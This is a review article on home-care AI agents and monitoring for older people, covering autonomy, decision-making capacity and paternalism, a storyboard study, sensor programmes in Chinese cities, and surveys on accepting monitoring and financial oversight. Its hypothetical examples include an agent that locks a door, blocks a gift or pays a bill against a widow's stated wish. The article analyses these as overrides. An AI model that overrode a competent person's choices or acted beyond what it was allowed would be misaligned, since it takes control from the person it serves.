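# When AI agents overstep in older people's homes: monitoring, reporting and overriding choices

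## The question and how researchers have studied it

An AI agent in an older person's home is software, with or without a robot body, that senses what happens there, draws conclusions, and acts or speaks on its own. Developers hope such agents will help people with failing memory keep living at home. An agent that can do this can also watch the person, report on them and overrule them, and it is unclear how much of this older people and their families will accept.

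Suppose a 79-year-old widow lives alone and has not paid her gas bill for two months. Her daughter, who lives an hour's drive away, is her caregiver, meaning a relative or friend who helps without pay. An agent with access to the widow's email and bank account could notice the missed payments and do nothing else. It could remind her. It could tell the daughter, which is a disclosure because the agent passes what it knows about the older person to someone else. It could block a large gift to a nephew until the widow has dealt with the gas company. Or it could pay the bill from her account, although she has always said she wants to handle her own bills. Blocking the gift and paying the bill are both overrides, because the agent prevents what she is trying to do or acts against her stated wish.

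These steps are ordered by how much the agent does, which may not match how much she would mind. A quiet payment to the gas company might bother her less than a message to her daughter. Much also depends on whom the agent works for when mother and daughter want different things, which the literature calls "agent affiliation".

### Why people are building such agents

In a housing survey by AARP (2024), the US organisation for people over 50, 75% of adults aged 50 and older wanted to remain in their current homes as they age. *Most older adults want to age at home, Pew finds* (2026) draws on a Pew Research Center survey in which 93% of Americans aged 65 and over lived in their own house or apartment, and 9% of that group had someone providing care there.

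Most of the help they rely on is unpaid. The Alzheimer's Association's *About Alzheimer's* estimates that nearly 13 million Americans care for someone with dementia without pay, and that they gave more than 19 billion hours in 2025, which works out at about 28 hours a week each. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Lee, Deshields and colleagues, 2025) points out that this help determines whether people in cognitive decline can stay at home. Paid help is scarce. The Alzheimer's Association's *Facts and Figures* estimates that the US will need nearly 800,000 additional direct care workers between 2024 and 2034, and *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025) cites a turnover rate of 99% among nursing assistants.

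*AI-Care* (2026) describes a chatbot agent added to an existing platform that relatives use to care for someone from a distance. The agent is meant to reduce the mental effort that the platform demands of a person with Alzheimer's disease, and to keep safety-critical answers tied to verified records. According to the paper, remote caregivers want tools that the person can use independently, with the caregiver supporting rather than directing them.

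Most of the work for such agents is in daily living tasks, the tasks a person must manage to live alone, such as cooking, transport, paying bills and keeping appointments. Researchers call these "instrumental activities of daily living". People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) often struggle with them. MCI means memory or thinking problems that go beyond normal ageing but fall short of dementia. About a third of people with MCI develop dementia within five years, according to figures that Chang and colleagues take from the Alzheimer's Association, so a diagnosis tells a family rather little about what the person will be able to decide for herself in a few years. Many people with MCI have no diagnosis.

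### Autonomy, capacity and paternalism

In everyday talk, autonomy often means doing without help, and in that sense every useful agent reduces its user's autonomy somewhat. Psychologists who study motivation use the word differently. In *Self-Determination Theory*, Ryan and Deci (2022) define being autonomous as acting with a full sense of volition, endorsement and choice. The opposite is being controlled, which means feeling pressured or compelled by something outside yourself. They separate autonomy from independence, so people can be "autonomously dependent" on a partner. The widow acts autonomously when she asks an agent to pay her gas bill every month, even though she depends on it, but she would be controlled if the agent took over the payments against her will.

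An article in Health Care Ethics USA discusses frail patients who can make decisions but lack the ability to act on them, which the ethicist Bart Collopy calls "executional capacity". An agent that carries out such a person's decisions gives her more autonomy than she had. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) also draws on the idea that a person can exercise autonomy by delegating a task to someone who will carry out her decision. The paper separates the agent's autonomy (how much it does without supervision) from the older person's, which it divides into making informed choices, pursuing her own goals, controlling the agent's settings, and managing her relations with other people responsibly. In a review of research on conversational agents for older adults' health, An found work on all of these except relations with other people. This gap is unfortunate because many of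 the hard cases involve a daughter or son.

Older people mix the two meanings when they talk about independence. For AARP's *Applied AgeTech in Real Life* (2026), 19 people aged 50 and over kept three-day diaries about AI, and 12 of them gave interviews. One participant, Mark, wanted to take care of himself without anyone's physical support, but he also allowed for some help: "You might have a support system, but you are the driver." Another, Albert, feared that AI would help him too much and leave him at its mercy. Both men were in the youngest group, aged 50 to 64, so they were anticipating old age.

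Some evidence links autonomy, in the psychologists' sense, to a better life in old age. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies of people in care homes. Residents who felt more autonomous also reported greater wellbeing (a correlation of 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match), and those who felt controlled reported less (−0.16). These correlations could arise because happier residents feel freer, but two randomised trials point towards a causal effect. Programmes built around autonomy reduced anxiety in one trial and increased physical activity in the other. The review left out people living in their own homes, so applying its findings to the widow is an extrapolation, though probably a safe one.

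Helping an older person is more straightforward when she has asked for help than when she refuses it. If she refuses, the right response depends heavily on her decision-making capacity, which is her ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time she must make it. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person is unable to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it even briefly, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. Section 2 requires that this inability result from an impairment of the mind or brain and concern a specific matter at "the material time". Her age or condition alone cannot establish it. Under the Act's opening principles, an unwise decision alone cannot establish it either, and every adult is presumed to have capacity until someone shows otherwise.

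The practical reasons for judging one decision at a time are that some decisions take less understanding than others and that abilities come and go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, which deals with medical choices, gives the examples of a person who may be drowsy after a dose of medicine and clear-headed before the next, or more confused among strangers than at home. The widow might be able to decide whom to invite for lunch but unable to weigh the terms of a loan. The judgment about each decision still has to be yes or no, because somebody must have final authority over it. Software that stores "has dementia" as a fixed fact about her cannot determine whether she is able to make a particular decision.

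Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes of a decision should affect how much ability a person needs to make it. Some would demand more ability from a patient who refuses a safe, life-saving treatment than from one who accepts it, since a mistaken refusal does far more harm. Critics reply that a person's abilities do not change with the size of the risk. The same dispute would arise if an agent applied a stricter test to an older person's decision to go out alone on a freezing night than to a decision to go out at noon.

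The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it limits a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without that person's consent, and is done only for that person's own good. By this definition, an ordinary reminder about the gas bill is not paternalistic. Taking away someone's car keys partly to protect other road users is a mixed case.

Soft paternalism means stepping in only when a choice is not informed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism means overruling a competent choice. In a standard example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him in a language he speaks. A soft paternalist would hold him back until they found out whether he knew about the damage, and would let him go if he knew and still wanted to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to hold him back even then. An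 agent that pauses the gift to the nephew until the widow confirms that she understands it is acting as a soft paternalist. If it still refuses after she confirms, it is acting as a hard paternalist. Soft paternalism is easier to defend, but it only works if someone can tell whether she understands what she is doing, which brings back the problem of capacity.

### A study with storyboards

Chang and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, have come closest to asking the people concerned about these cases. They wanted to find out how far an agent can acceptably intervene, and whether that limit changes as memory declines. They ran a storyboard study, in which people react to short illustrated scenes of a possible future technology. Designers also call this method "speed dating" because participants see many possible futures briefly instead of one at length.

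Chang and colleagues created scenes by varying how much the agent does on its own, how the characters are related and where they live, how healthy the older person is, and which daily living task is involved. They excluded situations that require physical help. According to the lead researcher's project page, the final set had 21 storyboards.

In one of them, Pat, who has memory impairment, is driving to the doctor with her son. She recently stopped at a green light, and he again suggests that he should do the driving. Pat calls it a one-time incident. The agent then says she had two more incidents last week, veering onto the shoulder and almost missing a stop sign. In another, Felix, who also has memory impairment and has wandered away before, is alone while his wife Veronica buys groceries. He walks to the front door, the agent locks it, and Veronica gets a message.

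The scenes fall into six domains. The right-hand column matches them to the steps in the widow's case.

| Domain | What the agent does | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Managing finances | Tells a woman she has been giving her niece unusually large sums; reports overspending to a spouse; recommends automatic payment after missed bills | Notice, remind, tell someone |
| Cooking | Tells a man he has repeated a step in a recipe | Remind |
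| Transport | Brings up further unsafe driving while a mother and son talk; picks a relative or friend to drive to an appointment | Tell someone, decide |
| Socialising | Suggests activities that friends with different impairments can share | Notice, suggest |
| Physical safety | Locks the door on a man who tends to wander, and alerts his wife | Block, tell someone |
| Health and hygiene | Prompts a wife to remind her husband about his exercises; tells a doctor about worrying behaviour; tells a daughter that her parent has gone days without bathing | Remind, tell someone |

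Locking the door is the only one of these sample acts that physically stops anyone, so the study is better suited to examining disclosure than overrides.

Trial runs led the team to make two changes that affect how to read the answers. Healthy older adults did not relate to characters with memory impairment, so the researchers drew a second set of storyboards, identical except that the characters were healthy. Each group then saw characters like themselves, which makes the scenes easier to imagine, but any difference between the groups' answers could come from the participants or from the characters they saw. The researchers also changed the wording, because people with memory problems reacted badly to "AI" and "agents" and were more open to the same scenes with a "bot". Interviewers explained "bot" with familiar words like "Siri", "Alexa" and "robots". The friendlier word may account for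 some of the goodwill in the interviews.

The 34 participants were 16 older adults who described themselves as healthy and nine pairs, each an older adult with memory problems and the relative who was their main caregiver. The healthy group ranged in age from 64 to 84, the people with memory problems from 60 to 83, and the caregivers from 20 to 80. The team recruited most of them through senior centres in lower-income areas because people with less money have higher rates of dementia and because earlier research had neglected them.

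The groups were less distinct than their labels suggest. Participants sorted themselves according to whether they regarded their own decline as typical ageing. On the questionnaire, seven of the 16 healthy participants and five of the nine caregivers reported memory problems, and only one person in the study had a diagnosis of MCI. In eight of the nine pairs, the two people seem to have lived together, so the study includes almost no caregivers who live elsewhere.

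Sessions lasted about an hour, in a private room at the centre or over video. A researcher read each storyboard aloud, asked a lead question about the need behind it, followed up with looser questions, and chose the next scene according to how the conversation was going. Healthy participants saw 5.9 storyboards on average, and the pairs saw 3.5. The pairs had only a little over 30 viewings between them, so only a few pairs can have seen a typical scene, and a striking remark about one scene may be the view of a single household. The members of each pair also attended together, and a mother may be less frank about her daughter's reporting when the daughter is in the room.

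Eight researchers then sorted quotations from the transcripts into clusters until they agreed on the arrangement. This is a reasonable way to discover why people accept or refuse an act, what they fear, and what would change their minds, but it cannot yield percentages. The write-up is rarely more precise than "several" or "many", though exact counts would not add much with a sample this small and local. Chang and colleagues caution that nobody in the study dealt with a real agent, so people might behave quite differently once they had one at home. They also did not interview professional caregivers, clinicians or other relatives. Everyone with memory problems was well enough to consent to the research, so their comments about severe decline were predictions about themselves.

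Other methods can fill some of these gaps. Lee and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Chang's, interviewed ten pairs about how they already coordinate care and protect privacy, so the interviews cover current habits rather than imagined ones. Percentages have to come from surveys and vignette experiments. In a vignette experiment, people judge a written scene whose details the researchers vary at random. This can isolate the effect of a single detail, such as whether the older person agreed beforehand, but the participants still have no agent in their homes.

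## Cameras and sensors that are always on

More than 17,000 older people in the Chinese cities of Hefei and Xiamen now live with sensors that run day and night and send an alert when something looks wrong. Most of these systems do far less than the agent in the widow's house. They cannot pay a bill, and many only register whether a door has opened. But an agent has to detect a problem before it can remind, report or override, so anyone who objects to constant monitoring will also object to the agent, however tactfully it responds to what it detects.

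### How a watched home raises an alarm

Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes a government-funded programme that began in 2025 in Luyang, a district of Hefei. More than 600 people who live alone, most of them 80 or older, have door sensors, smoke detectors and similar devices at home. If a door sensor registers nothing for 24 hours, a community worker gets a message by phone. The response has three tiers: family members, community workers and community officials. The district handles about a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one per home every seven weeks.

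Hefei now monitors more than 13,100 people citywide, according to 央视新闻's *智能门锁、用水检测预警 科技助力守护老人居家安全* (2026), a report from Chinese state television. The system issues a lower-level warning after 24 hours without door activity and a higher-level one after 48 hours. Other warnings draw on signals such as unusual electricity use. Warnings go to the person's children and to community workers. Before the sensors, Hefei had a "curtain pact", under which workers apparently checked residents' curtains from outside, but they could not see the windows of people on high floors. Checking someone's curtains every morning is also monitoring, so it is fairer to compare the door sensor with that than with no monitoring at all.

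On 15 June 2026 a 48-hour warning came in for Dong Xuehua, who lives alone. Community workers phoned several times, got no answer and went to her home. They then reached her relatives, who already knew that she was in hospital with lung trouble. A door sensor gives the same reading whether a resident has collapsed in the kitchen or gone to stay with her sister.

Putuo, a district of Shanghai, uses water meters instead. If a home uses less than 10 litres in a day, about two toilet flushes, an operator phones the resident. If nobody answers, the operator asks the family and the neighbourhood committee to check. The service had 953 alerts in a recent month, mostly because people were travelling, staying with their children or in hospital. Each false alarm requires only a phone call, but call centre staff learn whenever an older person spends a day or two somewhere else.

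Other sensors have the same weakness in different forms:

| Sensor | What it records | What can trigger an alert | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door contact | Each opening and closing | 24 or 48 hours without either | Staying in, or being away |
| Water meter | Litres used per day | Less than 10 litres | Travel, a stay with family |
| Motion sensor | Movement in a room, with the time | A change from the usual routine | A guest, a heatwave |
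| Radar | Position and movement, as a cloud of points | A fall, or a long time without moving | Exercise on the floor, a long nap |
| Mattress pad and flush counter | Body temperature, sleep, toilet use | A slight fever with more flushes than usual | A warm room, visitors |
| Camera | Everything in view | A relative or software detects a fall | Someone kneeling to reach a low shelf |
| Microphone | Speech and other sounds | An unusual noise at night | The television |

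Radar comes closest to detecting an emergency directly. 央视新闻 reports that 87 older people living alone in one Nanjing neighbourhood have radar units by the bed, in the living room and in the toilet. Software recognises the pattern of a fall by tracking the points that reflect the radar signal, without taking pictures. When one resident fell in the bathroom and could not get up, a social worker arrived within minutes. The neighbourhood has recorded three such rescues so far. AsiaOne's *Living alone, but not alone* (2026) describes a six-month pilot in Kuala Lumpur that will put radar and thermal sensors in up to 50 homes.

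Rescue counts are a poor measure of how well home sensors detect falls. Xiamen has fitted radar and similar devices for nearly 4,500 people and credits them with finding seven who had fallen and with helping more than 110 people who had sudden health problems. In Canada, one in three people over 65 falls each year, according to Congdon (2026), in *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer?* At that rate, about 1,500 of the people in Xiamen would fall in a year. Many of them would get up unaided or have a spouse at hand, and some of the devices are only months old, so the gap does not show that the devices missed hundreds of falls. But without a count of missed falls, the seven rescues are very little evidence of the devices' accuracy.

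More ambitious systems learn a person's habits and look for changes in them. *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* (Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who spends less time in the kitchen, which might mean that she has lost her appetite. *Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families when an aging parent's routine changes* (Schlosser, 2026) profiles a former Microsoft executive who built a camera-free product of this kind after his mother-in-law hurt herself in a fall and told no one. His motive is sympathetic, but she presumably had a reason for keeping quiet, and the product is meant to alert families even when a parent chooses not to tell them.

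The Canadian company CHAH Technology goes furthest towards prediction. Its system combines optical sensors that track movement with a mattress pad that measures sleep and body temperature, and the company is testing bathroom sensors that count toilet flushes. A slightly raised temperature together with more frequent toilet visits suggests a urinary tract infection. The company then sends a nurse within an hour to test for it, and antibiotics can follow within a couple of hours. These details come from Congdon's interview with the chief executive, and only a small group of private clients use the system so far. Its advantage over simpler systems is that a nurse tests the software's prediction before anyone acts on it.

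The evidence that these systems improve health is weaker than the sales material suggests. Chan, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence and User Considerations of Home Health Monitoring for Older Adults*, examined 94 systematic reviews and rated only 23 as medium or high quality. Among those 23, five of six reviews found that monitoring people with heart failure or chronic lung disease reduced hospital stays. Long-term general monitoring, such as with door or motion sensors, had the least evidence, and one review found no reduction in admissions to care homes. Chan and colleagues searched in 2021, and software has improved a lot since then. Still, families often buy these systems to keep someone out of a care home, and that benefit remains largely unproven.

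The systems also differ in whom they alert. The Hefei system alerts the local authorities and the family, CHAH alerts a medical team and relatives, and the former Microsoft executive's product alerts relatives. The older person's own agreement gets little attention in these accounts. In Xiamen, workers installed sensors in the living room and by the bed of a 78-year-old man, Zeng Tianhou, after a community survey and with his family's consent. The television report does not mention whether he consented. By contrast, one Canadian family liked the CHAH system but held back because their mother had dementia and could not actively consent to it.

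### Comfort among watchers and watched

The best recent figures on attitudes come from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection. *Attitudes, Privacy, and Adoption Barriers in the AgeTech Sector* (Wrigley, 2026) reports two online surveys that the polling company YouGov ran in the United States in March 2026. One covered 1,000 adults aged 55 and over, with an average age of 68. The other covered 1,005 people who help or care for someone over 55, found by screening 4,929 members of the public. YouGov weighted both samples to match the US population by age, gender, race and education.

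Each person read about two products, picked at random from four invented ones, and then rated statements such as "I would feel comfortable using this technology". Because the products were assigned at random, a difference between two products' scores is unlikely to reflect a difference in who rated them.

| Product | What it does | Older adults comfortable | Caregivers comfortable | Gap in points |
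|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectionConnection | AI companion; relatives can look in through the television's camera | 28.5% | 43.9% | 15.5 |
| Pocket Pal | Finds savings on medicines and groceries from health, shopping and location data | 31.6% | 45.5% | 13.8 |
| Power Pill | Dispenses medicines and alerts caregivers to missed doses | 45.0% | 53.6% | 8.6 |
| FinWisdom | Pays bills, manages money and flags odd transactions to user and caregivers | 30.8% | 37.7% | 6.9 |

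Wrigley concludes that older adults reject designs that feel like surveillance, and that the camera was the main reason for AffectionConnection's low score. The survey cannot establish the second claim, because AffectionConnection also chats, answers calls automatically and lets relatives set daily routines. To isolate the camera's effect, YouGov would have had to show half the respondents the same product without a camera. Older adults were almost as wary of FinWisdom and Pocket Pal, which have no camera. About 500 people in each group rated each product, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. The pill dispenser is the real exception among older adults, even though it also monitors people by telling caregivers about missed doses, possibly because a device with one obvious purpose is easier to accept.

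The gap between older adults and caregivers was 15.5 points for AffectionConnection, the camera companion, and 6.9 points for FinWisdom. By a rough calculation that doesn't allow for weighting, each gap has a margin of error of six points either way, so the first is clearly more than noise and the second is borderline. But the two groups answered different questions. Older adults rated their comfort with using the product, while caregivers rated their comfort with using it "as a caregiver". For AffectionConnection, this means that older adults imagined a relative looking in on them and caregivers imagined looking in on someone else, so some gap was almost inevitable. Because the two samples were unrelated, the results also can't show whether a particular mother and daughter would disagree.

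Low comfort is also different from refusal. Roughly half of the respondents could not say whether the products respected privacy. Wrigley argues that this uncertainty holds back adoption almost as much as distrust does, and that insurance coverage meaningfully helps only with people who already trust a product. The published figures do not fit the claim about insurance well. When respondents imagined that insurance would pay, interest rose by 0.68 points among those who trusted a product's privacy, 0.56 among the unsure and 0.30 among those who distrusted it. The increase among the unsure was much closer to that of the trusting group, which suggests that a clear explanation and a lower price could persuade many of them.

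The number of digital devices someone already owned was the strongest predictor of acceptance in both samples, while gender, income and education made no significant difference. Acceptance dropped between the late fifties and early sixties, levelled off, and dropped again from 80. Hefei has extended its door sensors to everyone over 80, so if Chinese attitudes are similar, the programme is aimed at the age group least willing to accept them.

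#### Passwords, consent and never asking to stop

Of the older adults, 68.8% said they shared no logins with helpers, yet 65% of the caregivers held at least some of the logins of the person they supported, and 20% held all of them. Wrigley calls this a paradox and suggests that older people keep up an appearance of independence while caregivers have access to their accounts.

The paradox may be only apparent, because the older adults and the caregivers were not pairs, and many people over 55 have no caregiver. The published question about passwords has no option for people without a helper, who would probably have ticked "I do not share any". If 48% of the older adults had a caregiver and 65% of those shared a login, then 31% of the whole sample would share one and 69% would not. That is almost exactly what the survey found, and it does not require anyone to have hidden anything. The 48%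 is an assumption chosen to fit the result, but it is not implausible. The caregivers' answers do show that many of them could already click "I agree" in someone else's name, which is worrying whether or not older adults hide that they share logins.

The report also states that about 79% of older adults reject having a caregiver consent on their behalf. The only matching item in the questionnaire is whether a helper or caregiver had *ever given* consent for them to a company's data collection. If the 79% are the people who answered "no", they were describing their past. Some of them might be happy for a daughter to consent for them, and others might have a daughter who already did so without telling them.

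Finally, 74.6% of caregivers supposedly reported that once monitoring is in place, the older adult never asks to reverse it. Wrigley takes this as a likely sign of "a permanent loss of data autonomy rather than ongoing enthusiasm". But here too, the actual question was different. Caregivers were asked whether, to their knowledge, an older adult had ever wanted to take back consent for data sharing on a device or app. The question did not refer to monitoring, and caregivers whose relative never had a monitoring device could also answer it. Even if the answers were about monitoring, silence could mean that the person is content, has forgotten the sensors, does not know that she can object, or has complained to somebody else. A study or a good monitoring service could distinguish these by asking the older people themselves every few months and showing them what the system had recorded.

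### Feeling watched and feeling replaced

Huang (2026), in *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults' Autonomy in Community Smart Care*, examined how intensive monitoring affects autonomy in the psychological sense, meaning people's sense of running their own lives. "Algorithmic care intensity" is how far people feel that automatic detection, reminders and recommendations shape their care. Huang proposed that high intensity reduces autonomy in two ways. One is perceived surveillance, the feeling that the system constantly observes and records one's life. The other is "decisional substitution", the feeling that the system now makes judgments one used to make oneself.

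Both ideas came up in interviews with 15 residents of Hangzhou, in eastern China. One comment was that there seemed to be "always eyes in the house", and another was that the speaker was no longer the first to decide many things. The interviewees also saw advantages, especially in alerts, health monitoring and fewer tiring trips to the doctor. They became more wary when a system went from displaying information to making judgements and arranging things.

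Huang randomly assigned 233 people aged 60 and over to read one of two stories. In the high-intensity story, a community care system continuously collected information about residents' activities, routines and health, generated alerts and suggestions, and used these to shape residents' care. In the low-intensity story, the system recorded and displayed basic information, and residents worked out their care in discussion with staff. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers of the high-intensity story averaged 3.66 for autonomy, against 4.06 for the other group. They also averaged higher on surveillance (4.27 against 3.95) and decisional substitution (4.43 against 4.13). These differences are modest, but they came from reading a single page of fiction. Living with such a system for years might have a larger effect, or a smaller one if people get used to it.

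Participants were randomly assigned to the stories, so the experiment is good evidence that the high-intensity description lowered the autonomy people expected to feel. It cannot show which part of the description had this effect, because the stories differed simultaneously in how much the system watched, how much it arranged, and how much residents talked things over with staff.

Huang then surveyed 298 people in Hangzhou and Ningbo who had used or encountered community care technology, such as health monitors or emergency call devices, within the past year. To estimate how much of the link between intensity and autonomy each feeling accounts for, the analysis multiplies two numbers. The first is how strongly intensity is associated with the feeling, and the second is how strongly the feeling is associated with autonomy when intensity and the other feeling stay the same. The result, called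 the indirect effect, is given in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread.

| Route | Intensity to feeling | Feeling to autonomy | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being watched | 0.440 | −0.344 | −0.151 |
| Having decisions made for one | 0.400 | −0.294 | −0.118 |

A person who scores one standard deviation higher on intensity scores 0.440 higher on surveillance, and each unit of surveillance goes with 0.344 less autonomy. Multiplying these gives an indirect association of −0.151. Including the route through the other feeling brings it to −0.269, and adding the remaining direct link of −0.087 gives the total association of −0.356. (Huang's own estimates of the indirect effects, −0.149 and −0.112, come from a resampling procedure and differ slightly.) The two feelings therefore account for about three quarters of the association. In the experiment, the same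 kind of calculation accounted for only about 39% of the drop in autonomy, so something else in the high-intensity story also bothered people, possibly having fewer conversations with staff.

Multiplying the effects along each route does not show that one step causes the next. The survey measured everything at one time, so the influence could run the other way. People who already feel that they have lost control may be quicker to feel watched and may see the system as more intrusive. Poor health could also lead to both more monitoring and less autonomy. Huang collected self-rated health and the number of chronic conditions, but the reported regressions adjust only for age, gender and education. Every score also came from the same questionnaire, so a respondent's low mood could make all their answers more negative. The experiment helps establish causation only for the first step of each route,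 because it randomly assigned the stories but not whether people felt watched.

In the survey, higher intensity went with a much stronger feeling that the system was deciding for people who had low digital literacy, meaning the ability to understand and use digital technology (a slope of 0.560). Among people with high literacy, the slope was 0.235. Literacy made no significant difference to the link between intensity and feeling watched. Huang suggests that people who understand the technology can treat its output as advice, but understanding a sensor doesn't stop it from recording. This is plausible, but the two results differ by little more than their combined margin of uncertainty, so literacy may help somewhat with both. If Huang is right, a class on how the system works would make the widow more confident about ignoring its suggestions, but only fewer or less revealing sensors would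 make her feel less watched.

### Why people accept monitoring, and on what terms

Older people see benefits in these systems. Fasoli, De Luca and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments*, reviewed 70 interview and focus-group studies of people aged 65 and over. Physical decline came up in 36 of the studies, and in 33 of those, participants said that technology could help, for instance by detecting falls or changes in health. Many also felt safer and hoped to stay longer in their own neighbourhood. One woman wanted a nurses' station to watch for slow changes in her daily pattern, which she said she would not notice herself.

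The objections are equally consistent across studies. The confidentiality of personal data came up in 24 studies, and participants in all of them thought technology made it worse. Control and surveillance came up in 19, and participants' views were mostly negative in 16 of those. Participants worried about burglars getting the data, smart speakers listening to conversations, and relatives "knowing too much". One participant compared home monitoring to life in East Germany. Others disliked the devices because they associated them with frailty and did not feel frail. These counts show how often a theme appears in the literature, not how many older people share it, and the review's search ended in March 2022.

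People are particularly hostile to cameras. In one of the studies that Fasoli and colleagues cite, participants did not mind a system that monitored them around the clock but refused to let it include a camera. Some companies use this hostility to sell alternatives. *Care Unfiltered*, from the home-monitoring firm Sensi.ai, likens a camera in the bedroom to a surveillance system. It is reasonable to treat cameras differently, because a door sensor records one fact while a camera records everything in front of it, and software can later extract information that nobody mentioned at installation. According to Xinhua, a community centre in Hefei already has a robot that analyses facial expressions and small body movements to report on an older person's mental state. Software could analyse footage from a family's fall-detection camera for the same purpose.

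Schoenfeld and colleagues surveyed 112 adults aged 50 and over in the New York area between 2018 and 2022 and held discussions with them. Early participants reacted so badly to any sensor that might show the shape of a body, including thermal ones, that the product's engineers switched to a radio sensor that produces no picture. Nobody wanted their children to see them undressed, and some did not want their families to know when they were "entertaining".

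In this study, health affected how many sensors people would accept more than anything else did. The odds of accepting several sensors in the bedroom were 3.66 times as high when participants were sick or recovering as when they were healthy, and 3.41 times as high for the bathroom. Odds are the number of people who accept divided by the number who do not, so these ratios make the change look larger than it is. If 20% accepted several bedroom sensors when healthy, for example, about 48% would when sick. That is still a big shift, and it occurs in the rooms where people most want privacy. Most participants had a college degree and only 20 lived alone, so the widow might answer differently. But the finding suggests offering monitoring for a limited period, such as the six weeks after an operation, and asking again at the end.

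Some participants were themselves caring for a spouse or another relative, and they wanted to know that everything was all right at home while they ran errands. The same people feared that if their own children knew too much, they would "have the talk with them" about moving out. So people's views of monitoring may depend less on what sort of person they are than on whether they are watching or being watched. A system can also frighten someone even when it works correctly, because an accurate record of a bad month could lead them to lose their home.

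Participants in Schoenfeld and colleagues' discussions insisted that they should be able to turn monitoring off, to protect their own privacy and that of grandchildren and other guests. But someone who turns off a fall detector has to remember to turn it on again, and failing memory is often the reason the family wanted it. Users may also stop using the off switch if it notifies their family each time. A pause of a few hours that ends automatically and notifies nobody would address most of the participants' concern, but it would leave the user without fall detection during that time.

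## An agent that watches the bank account

The widow's bank statement shows her bills, gifts and mistakes, and sometimes the first sign of fraud. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing more than $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, up 59% on the year before (Almazora, 2026, *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*). Victims rarely get the money back. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, collected 13,082 Reddit posts about scams on older people, and only 5.5% of the posts that gave an outcome reported recovering any money. So there is a strong case for catching a bad payment before it leaves the account.

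An agent with access to a bank account may have any of four powers: seeing transactions, warning the owner, warning someone else, and stopping or making payments. Only about three in ten older adults in Wrigley's survey were comfortable with an AI money manager, but that product combined most of these powers, so the figure doesn't show which ones people objected to.

### Reactions to the money storyboards

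In one of the scenes that Chang and colleagues showed people, an agent notices unpaid bills and recommends automatic payment. A 71-year-old man in the healthy group did not think this applied to him ("You could forget sometimes, but I don't forget"), although he had reported memory problems on the study's questionnaire. A 74-year-old woman had a better reason to turn down help with money, since she looks at her account almost every day. Several people in this group saw paying their bills as the key to staying in their homes, and one worried about ending up homeless. These concerns give them good reason to want a safety net, but may also make a suggestion of automatic payment seem like a judgment of whether they can still cope.

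In another scene, an agent reports overspending to a spouse. The same 71-year-old approved because the agent and the couple had been together so long: "So he did the right thing, because it could have wound up worse." A 69-year-old man with memory problems saw an agent alert an older person's child to unusual purchases that broke the monthly budget. For him, one expensive month would not be reason enough to tell his children, but he said they would need to know "if I reach the point where I'm making mistakes like this frequently".

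Others wanted the agent kept away from money. They regarded the agent as an outsider and money as a family matter. A 68-year-old man said that finances were none of its business and that getting involved "can backfire on you", even though he lives alone and had reported needing help with daily cognitive tasks. Yet some healthy participants liked the idea of an agent that managed their budget.

Participants were also uncomfortable with an agent asking a friend to repay a loan. An 84-year-old woman would have talked to the friend herself and turned to the agent only if the friend still didn't pay. A request from software could embarrass both of them, and she might value the friendship more than the money. The objection has little to do with privacy, since the friend already knows about the loan.

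Chang and colleagues quote no reaction to the scene in which an agent tells a woman that she has been giving her niece unusually large sums. This is a pity, because the scene raises the question of what an agent should do when the spending it detects benefits a relative.

### What people accept from relatives and banks

Relatives already do much of what such an agent would do. Devon Fields Consulting's *Hidden Heroes* (2026) presents a YouGov survey of 849 UK adults who had helped someone with banking or money in the previous year. About 45% were helping someone over 65. Of all the helpers, 37% checked a balance with or for the person, 29% made or scheduled payments, 28% helped spot or prevent scams, and 21% used the person's card to shop or pay a bill. More than half (54%) had no formal authority, such as a power of attorney. The sample does not represent the whole country, but it leaves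 little doubt that many people let someone they trust see their account and even spend from it.

Older people often share passwords with those who help them online. *Unofficial Proxies* (Latulipe, Dsouza and Cumbers, 2022) found that people who help through online banking often know the older person's login details. When researchers drafted password advice for older people in Ireland, a workshop group found it too restrictive, and many participants said they shared passwords with a trusted relative to get help online. The revised advice in *I'm 73, you can't expect me to have multiple passwords* (2025) accepts sharing with trusted people when necessary. This shows that people accept being seen by someone they have chosen, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept being seen by software that a company runs.

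There is less evidence about warnings to the account's owner. In the UK survey, 13% of helpers said that the person they helped had been scammed before and wanted someone to double-check transactions. An agent's warning would be roughly the second opinion these people had asked for.

The best evidence on warning someone else comes from US brokerage firms, which must make reasonable efforts to get the name of a "trusted contact" for each ordinary customer. The firm may call this person if it cannot reach the customer or suspects exploitation, but the contact gets no power over the account. *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), from the firms' regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), cites a 2024 survey in which 42% of investors had named a trusted contact and 53% had not. Among those who had not, 49% were willing to name one and 81% did not recall being asked to. So about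 two thirds of investors either had a contact or would accept one. They were not all old, and probably few had experienced the firm calling their contact. Still, many of them had named a real person, which is better evidence than approval of a storyboard.

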